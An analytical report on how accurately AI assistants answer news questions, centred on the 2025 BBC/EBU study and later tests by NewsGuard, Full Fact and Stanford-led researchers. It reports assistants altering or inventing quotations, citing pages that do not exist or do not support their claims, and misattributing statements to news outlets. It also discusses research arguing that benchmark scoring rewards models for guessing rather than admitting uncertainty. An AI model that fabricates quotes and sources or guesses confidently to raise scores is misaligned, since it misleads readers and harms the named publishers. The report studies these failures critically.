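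Price (2025) reported in *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* that 91% of answers had at least minor issues, including the 51% with significant ones. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in more than 60% of its answers, and Perplexity did best at just over 40%, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*. Of the 62 answers that quoted BBC articles, eight contained a quotation that was altered or did not appear in the cited article. The BBC's Pete Archer told Borchardt (2025) that he had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps not so much.

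Some of the errors could have done harm. According to Gemini, the National Health Service advises smokers to quit by methods other than vaping, when it recommends vaping to them. Copilot wrote that the French rape survivor Gisèle Pelicot discovered the crimes through blackouts and memory loss, but she learned of them when police showed her videos they had found. Asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied entirely on a BBC live page from 2022. Perplexity described Iran's actions in the Middle East as "restrained" and Israel's as "aggressive", citing a BBC article that contained neither description.

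These findings covered only one publisher and one language, so the faults might have come from something peculiar to the BBC's website or from unusually strict BBC reviewers.

### How 22 broadcasters repeated the test

The EBU and BBC repeated the test with 22 broadcasters in 14 languages to find out whether the problem was wider. The organisers wrote 30 core questions based on what audiences had searched for, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" They preferred questions that as many of the broadcasters as possible had covered, so that the assistants would have material to find. They did not choose questions for their difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

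Each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of the four assistants, with the default settings and a new chat for every question. Eighteen translated the questions, and the other four used English. The broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test. Every question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting. NPR, for example, entered "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

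Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, took part in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the total to 23 sets of answers. With 30 questions and four assistants, the maximum was 2,760 answers. Refusals, technical failures and reviewer absences reduced this to 2,709. Some broadcasters also added their own questions about local or national news, which produced another 353 answers. The main percentages exclude these answers, but the published examples include them.

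In all, 271 journalists reviewed the answers without seeing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited pages support the claims;
- whether the answer distinguishes opinion from fact;
- editorialisation, where the answer used the broadcaster's own content;
- whether there is enough context for a reader who is not an expert.

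For each criterion, journalists chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and otherwise minor. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. A project team at each broadcaster then checked the evidence for every significant issue, and the central team made a further check.

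### One question and three wrong answers

One of the core questions was "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but several answers in late May still named Francis.

When the Swedish-language team at Yle, a Finnish broadcaster, questioned ChatGPT on 28 May, the answer described Francis as the current leader of the Roman Catholic Church. It linked to Wikipedia's article on Yle as the source for a sentence about his election, but that article does not contain the claim.

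Gemini gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS the same wrong name on 29 May, and Copilot did so the next day. Gemini provided no link and recommended searching the NOS websites for articles about Francis. Copilot linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis, called him the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

Under the study's definitions, all three answers have a significant accuracy issue. ChatGPT's also has a sourcing issue because of the irrelevant link, and Gemini's has one because it gave no direct link, which the organisers treated as significant. Each answer counts only once towards the main result, however many issues it has.

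### The results by type of fault

The reviewers found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant issues. The general accuracy column comes from the counts in the study's appendix and leaves out the separate question about quotes.

| Assistant | Answers | Any criterion | Sourcing | General accuracy | Quotes (of answers with quotes) | Context |
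|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Sourcing was the most common problem. Some answers had no links, and others had links that did not support what the assistant had written. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK received links to pages that had never existed on its site, and worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on polarising subjects. Perplexity attached nine links from the Flemish broadcaster VRT to an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three of them. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

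In the study, 20% of answers had a significant issue with either general accuracy or the accuracy of direct quotes. Many of these answers were out of date. When asked about bird flu, for example, Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

Missing context could make a correct number misleading. ChatGPT told VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

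The remaining criteria produced fewer significant issues. About 6% of answers confused opinion with fact. Among the 2,221 answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 6% added opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. Gemini, for example, listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. SVT objected that it had only reported other people's criticism.

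Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had a significant issue with those quotes. In one case, the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. The answer included two quotations, attributed to the Unite union and the city council, that reviewers could not find in the cited articles or anywhere else. Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, had also said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", which Perplexity changed to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" but kept in quotation marks. The meaning is similar, but a reader would believe she had used those words.

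The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 core and custom questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first test.

### How much of the 45% comes from Gemini

The overall figure is close to a simple average of four assistants, one of which did much worse than the others. Weighting each assistant's rate by its number of answers gives:

(675 × 0.76 + 675 × 0.37 + 678 × 0.36 + 681 × 0.30) ÷ 2,709 ≈ 1,211 ÷ 2,709 ≈ 45%

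Without Gemini, the rate is about 34% (698 of 2,034). That is still high, but it is noticeably lower than the headline figure. The headline figure also gives the four assistants equal weight, regardless of how many people use each.

Gemini did poorly mostly because of its sourcing. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to verify, such as attributing a statement to a broadcaster while linking to someone else. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers.

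Gemini had the lowest rate of significant issues with general accuracy, with 94 in 675 answers. Perplexity had 111 in 681, Copilot 124 in 675 and ChatGPT 135 in 678. The gap between Gemini and Perplexity could be chance, but the gap between Gemini and ChatGPT probably is not. When faulty quotes are included, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%, and Gemini's advantage disappears. Gemini was therefore about as accurate as the others despite having by far the worst overall score, and anyone who chose a different assistant because of the 76% figure would mainly get better links.

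The choice of questions also affects the result. Leaving sourcing aside, reviewers found significant issues in 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup. More questions like the World Cup one would have lowered the total, and more about breaking news would probably have raised it. The 45% therefore describes well how the assistants handled these 30 questions, but it does not measure the share of all AI news answers that are faulty.

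### Whether assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time"

The 45% figure does not measure how often an assistant gets a news report wrong, although the headline of the EBU's press release suggests that it does.

An answer could be entirely correct and still count towards the 45% if it had no link or left out important context. Since 20% of answers had a significant accuracy issue, including faulty quotes, the other 25% must have been counted for different reasons. The reviewers therefore found no significant factual error in more than half of the answers behind the headline. Those answers may still have been poor, because a reader cannot check a claim without a source and, as the climate example shows, missing context can mislead badly. But "had a significant fault" would have been a more accurate headline than "misrepresent news content".

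The study's closest test of the "Facts In, Facts Out" slogan is its measure of how accurately answers reported the participating broadcasters' content. Of the answers that referred to this content as a source, 15% misreported it through significant inaccuracies or faulty quotes. That is about 330 answers, if these are the same 2,221 answers that the organisers used to measure editorialisation.

According to the appendix, each of the four assistants significantly misreported the broadcaster's news in 12% to 14% of the answers that used it. Gemini had the lowest rate by a small margin. These figures exclude the separate question about quotes.

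Even the 15% figure does not exactly match the slogan. It includes cases in which an assistant named a broadcaster without evidence that it had used anything the broadcaster published. Perplexity, for instance, attributed to Czech Radio the claim that surrogacy is illegal in Czechia, where the law does not regulate it, without linking to a Czech Radio report. The figure also leaves out distortions of other publishers' work. Still, roughly one answer in seven attributed a serious error to a named news organisation, which is enough to justify the campaign's complaint without the larger number.

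### Whether the assistants improved between the two tests

Only the BBC took part in both tests, so its results are the only ones that can be compared. The share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 37% of 237 answers in May and June 2025. The second sample includes answers to the BBC's custom questions as well as the core ones.

A rough margin of error shows whether a fall of 14 percentage points could be chance. For a share *p* among *n* answers, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which is about 5 points for the first test and 6 for the second. Combining the two gives a margin of about 8 points for the difference, so the real fall was probably between 6 and 22 points. The true margin is wider, because each question produced up to four answers and a hard question could cause all the assistants to make mistakes.

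The assistants improved most clearly in how they presented their answers. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the number without any direct link fell from 25 to one. Missing context fell from 22% to 13%. Significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Gemini's rate of accuracy issues fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement.

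Another weakness of the comparison is that the BBC changed both the products and the questions between tests. The first test used ChatGPT's Enterprise version and the Pro versions of Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used only free versions. If paying customers get better answers, this change hid some of the improvement. The change in questions may have made the improvement look larger than it was. The organisers had to coordinate 22 broadcasters, so they settled the questions further in advance, and fewer concerned stories that were still developing when the assistants answered. Assistants are known to struggle with such stories.

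These effects may cancel out, but the data do not show whether they do. The results support a cautious claim that the assistants gave the BBC better answers in mid-2025 than six months earlier, but they do not provide a reliable rate for projecting future improvement.

### The judges and how far they agreed

Even with the assistants' names hidden, a reviewer who had read several of Gemini's answers could probably recognise others, because they often credited a broadcaster without a link. The reviewers' employers also had an interest in the result.

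That interest matters more for some faults than for others. Anyone can confirm that a pope is dead, that a link is missing or that a quotation does not appear in an article. Context and editorialisation require more judgement, and some reviewers set a demanding standard. The Dutch reviewers criticised ChatGPT for describing measures against climate change as "positive", a word many readers would not have noticed, because some people might consider the measures inadequate or harmful. A panel with less at stake might well have recorded fewer faults of this sort, but it would have had less room to disagree about sourcing, which contributed most to the total.

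*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a later evaluation of AI news answers that drew its judges more broadly, from intelligence analysis, foreign policy, journalism, law, economics and academia, and had a bipartisan advisory board. The stated reason is that the exercise would fail if the experts appeared to represent one political camp, and the same reasoning applies to a panel drawn from one profession.

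The EBU and BBC also did not report how often two journalists agreed when they graded the same answer. Researchers who rely on human judges usually have several of them grade some of the same material and then publish a measure of agreement. Without that measure, it is hard to tell how much a score depends on the answer and how much on the reviewer. The 271 journalists reviewed 3,062 answers, an average of about 11 each.

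To make the grading consistent, the organisers provided written and video instructions with examples of minor and significant issues, and the project teams checked the serious ones afterwards. Even so, the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets. For accuracy the range was 8% to 40%. Each set had only about 120 answers, so chance explains part of the spread, but a difference of 41 points is too large for chance alone.

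The assistants may perform worse in some languages. For example, they were less likely to omit links when they answered in English. But language cannot explain every gap between broadcasters. DW, which also worked in English, found notable flaws in 53% of answers and accuracy problems in 29%, compared with 37% and 25% for the BBC. DW's reviewers may have been stricter, or the assistants may have handled DW's content less well. If journalists at two different broadcasters had graded the same few hundred answers, the results would have helped to separate these explanations.

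This kind of disagreement makes rankings of countries unreliable, and the EBU and BBC warned against making them. It affects the comparison between assistants less, because every broadcaster tested all four. It is also compatible with the claim by the EBU's Jean Philip De Tender that the failings were not isolated, because even the most favourable set of reviews found significant issues in a quarter of the answers.

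### The effect of asking for a particular source

The organisers began questions with instructions such as "Use BBC News sources where possible" to see how assistants treat the broadcasters' work. Few people phrase questions this way, and the instruction may have caused some of the faults the organisers counted. They themselves suggested that Gemini might have responded to it by writing "according to NPR" without finding an NPR article. In one answer to NPR, Gemini attributed most of its points to NPR but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR.

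If the instruction caused Gemini's poor sourcing, the overall result for ordinary questions could be much closer to the other three assistants' average of 34%. The instruction may also have affected those three. ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes told users that a broadcaster had published nothing on a subject when it had, an error that would rarely occur if nobody had asked for that broadcaster.

In the organisers' defence, the assistants could still use other sources, and the reviewers did not mark them down for doing so. An assistant that cannot find a suitable article can also say so rather than invent a connection. Lifting the blocks also gave the assistants access to reporting that many of them could not normally use.

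The organisers did not ask any of the questions both with and without the instruction, which would have shown how much it affected the answers. Their results are therefore stronger evidence of what happens when someone asks for a broadcaster's news than of what happens in everyday use. The 15% figure for misreported content is least affected, because it covers only answers that referred to the broadcaster.

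### How often human journalists make mistakes

The study measured how often assistants fell short of what journalists expect, but not how often journalists would have done so themselves. The EBU and BBC acknowledged that all media organisations occasionally make errors like these, but research suggests that newspapers make them more often than that.

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley, an American researcher, cut 1,000 articles out of three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. They found errors in 46% of the articles for which he got results. Others have used his method ever since. Jonathan Stray reproduces a table by the journalism scholar Scott Maier that lists eight American studies between 1936 and 2005, in which the share of stories with errors ranged from 41% to 61%.

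The largest of these, by Maier and Philip Meyer, covered 3,287 stories from 14 newspapers. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that the people cited in the stories found factual errors in 48% of them. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl later noted that the figure rises to 61% when subjective errors, such as missing information or exaggeration, are included. When Porlezza and colleagues repeated the exercise with five regional newspapers in Switzerland, 60% of stories contained a factual error.

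According to the BBC/EBU study's appendix, reviewers found significant problems with general accuracy in 464 of the 2,709 answers and minor ones in another 840. Together these make up 48% of the answers, the same share as in Maier's American newspapers, though the comparison is rough.

The match is a coincidence and does not show that assistants are as reliable as reporters. Charnley's method counts a misspelt name or a wrong age as an error, and the people cited in the American stories rated the severity of the factual errors at only 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also judging coverage of themselves. Earlier researchers found that reporters often disputed sources' complaints, and that sources were more lenient with reporters they knew.

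The tasks differed too. A reporter has to establish what happened, often on a deadline and from people who disagree, while the assistants only had to answer short questions about events the broadcasters had already covered. The difference is clearest with quotations, because a reporter may mishear a speaker or take poor notes, but an assistant with access to the article can copy the words exactly. In the American study, 21% of stories misquoted someone, according to the people cited. Of the assistants' answers that included direct quotes, 40% had at least a minor problem with them.

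A fair test would give journalists the same 30 questions and a few minutes for each, then mix their answers with the assistants' before reviewers graded them. Without such a test, nobody can say whether 45% is much worse than a competent person would manage. The newspaper studies do show that zero is the wrong standard. The EBU and BBC asked what is "good enough" but did not answer the question.

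They also argued that news organisations, unlike AI companies, have robust ways to identify and correct their errors. A study by Maier, described in Slate, casts doubt on this. People cited in American newspaper stories found factual errors in 1,220 of them, and the newspapers published corrections for 23, less than 2%. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. Editors cannot correct mistakes that nobody reports to them, and today's public broadcasters may do better than American dailies did in the 2000s. But a right to complain is less useful if complaints rarely lead to corrections.

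News publishers are still more accountable for their errors than AI assistants are. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court quashed Peter Sullivan's conviction, but the BBC article it cited made clear that the police had done so while his appeal was under way. The BBC reviewer considered this unfair to the police and thought it would have led to an editorial complaint. If the BBC had published the sentence, the police would have known where to complain, and every reader of the article could have seen the correction. An assistant may write it for only one user, and the police may never learn of it.

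### The age of the results

The broadcasters tested products that the companies have since replaced. In May and June 2025, ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o by default and Gemini's used 2.5 Flash. By 16 October, six days before the EBU announced the results, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's free users to a basic version of GPT-5, but Gemini's default model had not changed.

Publications still quote these figures, although the versions of the assistants that were tested have been replaced. Advanced Television repeated the 45% in July 2026, when it reported the EBU's call for binding rules on AI companies, and gave the study's date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an academic test of chatbots, wrongly attributes the 51% from the BBC's first test to the joint study with the EBU. Both results date from 2025, so it is a mistake to quote them as a description of current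 assistants.

Later tests used different questions and judges, so their results are not a direct update of the 45% figure. Repeating the original study would be slow, because reviewers reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The EBU and BBC accepted that they would need a less labour-intensive method to publish results regularly.

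## Why assistants get news wrong and whether they are improving

The BBC/EBU reviewers recorded what was wrong with each answer but could not see how the assistant had produced it. Other researchers have since traced more of that process, and their results suggest that most factual errors about recent news arise while the assistant is looking for pages to use, before it writes anything.

### From a correct article to a wrong answer

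In an invented example, a newspaper correctly reports on 3 March that rail workers have voted that day to strike from 17 March, and it quotes their leader as saying "we were left with no choice". Someone then asks an assistant when the strike starts. The assistant answers in five steps, each of which can introduce an error.

An assistant asked about the news first decides whether to search the web. If it doesn't search, it relies on what its model learned in training, which may have ended before the event. Asked about a recent strike vote, for example, it may describe last year's strike. This may explain some of the answers that named Francis as pope a month after his death.

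*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a study led by Stanford researchers, shows how much accuracy depends on search. From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions. The models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini. Each question asked for a detail from an article published that day by one of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Turkish. On the English questions, models that could search got 89% to 97% right. With search switched off, they got 51% to 61% right; random guessing among the five options would have scored 20%.

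An assistant that does search has to choose among the pages it finds. For the rail strike, it may pick an article about a walkout two years ago. The Stanford-led team used three AI models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers in the main test by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had not found enough relevant material, and in another 33%, it had used a page on the right subject that gave different details. These shares are approximate because all three models agreed on only 55% of the errors.

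Some of these errors were disagreements between sources rather than false answers. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping pages put the figure at 10% to 12%. A chatbot that gave the higher figure had reported its source accurately, but the researchers marked it wrong because it differed from the BBC's article.

The models got 79% of the Hindi questions right, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, and they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. However, the researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages up the search results, so people asking from India might get better answers.

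Next, the model reads text from the chosen pages. The rail article contains two dates, and the model may attach the wrong one to the strike and answer "3 March". In the February test, models confused an event's date with the publication date, and a decree's date with that of the vote before it. They also attached facts to the wrong person or organisation, or dropped a word such as "proposed". But misreading a correct source accounted for only 3% of the errors, and attaching facts to the wrong person or organisation for under 5%. A multiple-choice question covers a single detail, so a model has more opportunities to misread an article when summarising all of it.

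The model can also introduce errors as it writes. It composes the answer word by word instead of pasting text from the page, so the union leader's "we were left with no choice" may become "we had no alternative", still in quotation marks. It may also name the wrong speaker. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an answer in which Claude attributed two quotations to Raul Grijalva, a member of Congress who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva.

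Sometimes a model answers from its training or its own inferences instead of from what the page states. The Stanford-led team found this in 8% of the errors. One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, but models chose the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles). The researchers counted that as wrong, though they acknowledged that the question was arguably ambiguous.

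Finally, the assistant attaches links. A sentence about the strike date may link to a page that does not exist, or to one that does not mention the date. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses given are invented. Deep research agents read many pages and write a long report with references.

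Links to real pages that do not support the text are harder to spot. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of Google's AI Overviews between 13 March and 21 April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with its cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with one another.

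The true rate is probably lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of social media and video pages, which may have supported some of the claims. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather forecasts also changed between when Google wrote a summary and when the researchers fetched the page. The overall rate is not a rate for news, because about half of the searches were about sport. The rate for politics was 6%.

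Adding more links or reading more pages does not solve the problem. In the February test, 98% of GPT-5's answers had at least one link, yet it came fifth of the six models for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro linked least often and came third. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which compares 14 models working as research agents, reports that as the agents searched more deeply, their citations became less factually accurate. The links still worked and led to relevant pages, so a reader who checked only that would not have noticed the decline.

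### The reward for guessing

Many of these failures would do less harm if the assistant said that it had not found the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have in effect trained models not to say so. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

The argument concerns the standard tests, called benchmarks, that developers use to compare models. In most of them, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a 20% chance, for example, a model can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know".

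Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions and each can answer 70 correctly without guessing. The first leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses on those 30, gets 6 right and scores 76. It ranks higher even though it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the first would still score 70 and the second would score 52.

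Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. For a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer would cost *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right would then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and the guess with a 20% chance has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With a threshold of 75% the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three), and at 90% it is nine. A small penalty may not be enough. If a wrong answer costs only a quarter of a point, the same guess breaks even.

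"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. It argues that adding a few special tests for false statements would not change much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

Assistants that search the web have the same incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing convincing. The paper also shows that training itself causes some errors, even when the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. The same reasoning applies to a detail that only one local newspaper reported, unless the assistant looks it up.

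The paper explains why developers might end up with models that guess, but it does not show that benchmark scores caused any particular error about the news. None of the ten benchmarks tests news answers. The explanation fits some errors better than others. An assistant that finds no article and names a date anyway is guessing. One that finds an outdated article and repeats it is relying on the wrong evidence rather than guessing, and it might be confident enough to pass a threshold.

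Tests of news answers can create the same incentive to guess. The main February test gave no credit for declining to answer, so guessing could raise a model's score but not lower it. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists an over-confident tone as a separate fault, which would give developers a reason to measure it.

### Fewer refusals and more false claims

NewsGuard has measured what happened as chatbots stopped declining to answer. Its researchers regularly ask leading chatbots about false claims circulating online. A chatbot can repeat the claim, debunk it or decline to respond.

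NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. Refusals also fell between the BBC's first test and its joint study with the EBU. The EBU and BBC concluded that assistants had become more willing to answer "whether or not they are capable" of answering well.

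NewsGuard's headline covers only the increase in false claims, but correct answers increased as well. Subtracting the published figures from 100% gives the share of debunks, and Kalai and colleagues' scoring then shows how much the verdict depends on the cost of an error:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
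| Score per 100 prompts if errors cost nothing | 51 | 65 |
| Score per 100 prompts if each error costs one point | 33 | 30 |

Whether the chatbots improved depends on how much worse a false answer is than a refusal. NewsGuard's "fail rate" counts both as failures, and by that measure the chatbots improved a good deal, from 49% to 35%. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, they got slightly worse. The campaigners would presumably consider a false answer more harmful than that, since it may damage a named news outlet and a refusal does not. On their view the chatbots clearly got worse.

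NewsGuard blames the increase in false claims on web search. Chatbots that used to cite the limits of their training began searching a web that includes Russian disinformation sites and AI-written content farms. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the companies also updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts. Because both changes happened in the same year, the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

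The results varied widely between chatbots. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17% and ChatGPT in 40%, according to Euronews (2025). Perplexity's rate rose from zero in 2024 to 46%. NewsGuard (2025) found in its June round that chatbots have particular difficulty with breaking news, because false claims can spread before reliable reports appear.

The rate has since fallen somewhat. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little more than 28% of the time in January 2026, down from 35% but well above the 18% of August 2024. The round used ten claims, and NewsGuard chooses new ones as they spread, so an easier set could explain some of the fall. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots again in May 2026 and provides the results on request.

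### Tests since the BBC and EBU study

The EBU (2025) hoped to repeat its research regularly, but neither it nor the BBC appears to have published a new round in 2026. Other organisations have run their own tests.

Full Fact began a benchmark in 2026 that comes closest to regular independent monitoring. For ten weeks its team put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. It then graded the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, on five criteria:

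- factuality, meaning whether the claims are accurate and match the evidence;
- transparency about sources, uncertainty and the difference between fact and opinion;
- timeliness, including whether the chatbot recognises that its information may be out of date;
- consistency over time and between different wordings of a question;
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and the avoidance of misinformation on matters important to democracy.

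The results were mixed. Besides the outdated figures and the confusion between UK nations, Full Fact found that chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases, the answers to a question changed materially over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. A test on a single day would miss such changes. A Turkish news report that appears to describe the same benchmark, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to the report, their answers tended to be incomplete, lacking in context or poorly sourced.

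Full Fact's reviewers have less at stake than the broadcasters' journalists did, because Full Fact is neither a conventional news publisher nor an AI company. The benchmark is too narrow to give a general error rate, since it has only 22 questions, many of them about British public life. Full Fact plans further reports over the following year, which could show whether the same faults recur.

The Stanford-led test is the most favourable to the companies. The models scored high even though the questions covered details that had been in the news for less than a day. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% of the questions right, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and GPT-4o mini (69.0%).

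However, the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. On 6 April the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the five options. Accuracy was 87% with the options and about 71% without them, though the models ranked in the same order. The researchers did not ask people the same questions, so the test does not show how well a person with a search engine would have done.

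In May 2026, Forum AI published results from a test of longer answers, which contained many more errors. The 3,136 prompts covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health, education and consumer questions. About 30% of the four chatbots' 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day, but others were serious. Gemini, for example, put 2026 increases in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

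Forum AI used AI judges to grade the answers, after adjusting them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. That rate is reasonable for a test of this size, but the remaining 14% is larger than the 9% error rate Forum AI reported for ChatGPT. Forum AI also sells evaluations, so it has an interest in showing that companies need them. Its most striking figure, that 90% of answers about the midterm elections were flawed, combines factual errors with political slant and poor sources, so, like the 45% from the BBC/EBU study, it does not measure how often the chatbots got the facts wrong.

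### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news, and a false detail in a question can mislead an assistant that would otherwise have answered correctly. The Stanford-led team tested this over four days by changing one fact in questions about North American news. One question asked about six avalanche survivors, and one of the options accurately described the nine victims instead. A sixth option let the model answer that it had too little information.

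The four models got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions from the same days right. On questions altered to include a false detail, Grok 4 got 70% right, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude detected 78% of the false details but often chose a wrong option anyway. The researchers used only 100 English questions per model and designed them to mislead, so these scores do not show how often ordinary users get a wrong answer because their question contains a false detail.

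Chatbots handled misleading questions much better in a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. The test covered 15 false narratives from foreign propaganda, with one neutral and one leading question about each. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

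NPR's standard was fairly strict. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, repeated a fabricated report that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and added in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, which NPR did not count as a success. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

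The two results may differ because of what the assistants could find. NewsGuard had already published a fact check of each narrative in NPR's test, and other outlets had presumably covered some of them. The Stanford-led team had just invented its false details, so no one had published a correction. A chatbot that depends on search is likely to do better when someone has already checked the claim. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that he had found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

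A trial that Full Fact started in February 2026 supports this explanation. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about each claim just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, most of the models wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real, and all of those answered correctly once the fact check was online.

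A published correction did not always help. Two Gemini models continued to treat an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II space mission. Grok stopped repeating a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, after the fact check appeared, but then incorrectly answered that he was not the mayor.

The 39 errors Full Fact found do not give an error rate, because it chose claims that were already misleading people and did not report the errors as a share of all answers. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used a connection for software developers, which differs from the products most people use. Google added that some of the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had told it about the errors and published its fact checks.

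### Which results can be compared

Only two series of tests come close to allowing a fair comparison over time. In the BBC's two tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. In NewsGuard's tests, false claims rose and then partly fell back. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. An assistant may have become better at summarising ordinary news while repeating more of the falsehoods it finds online.

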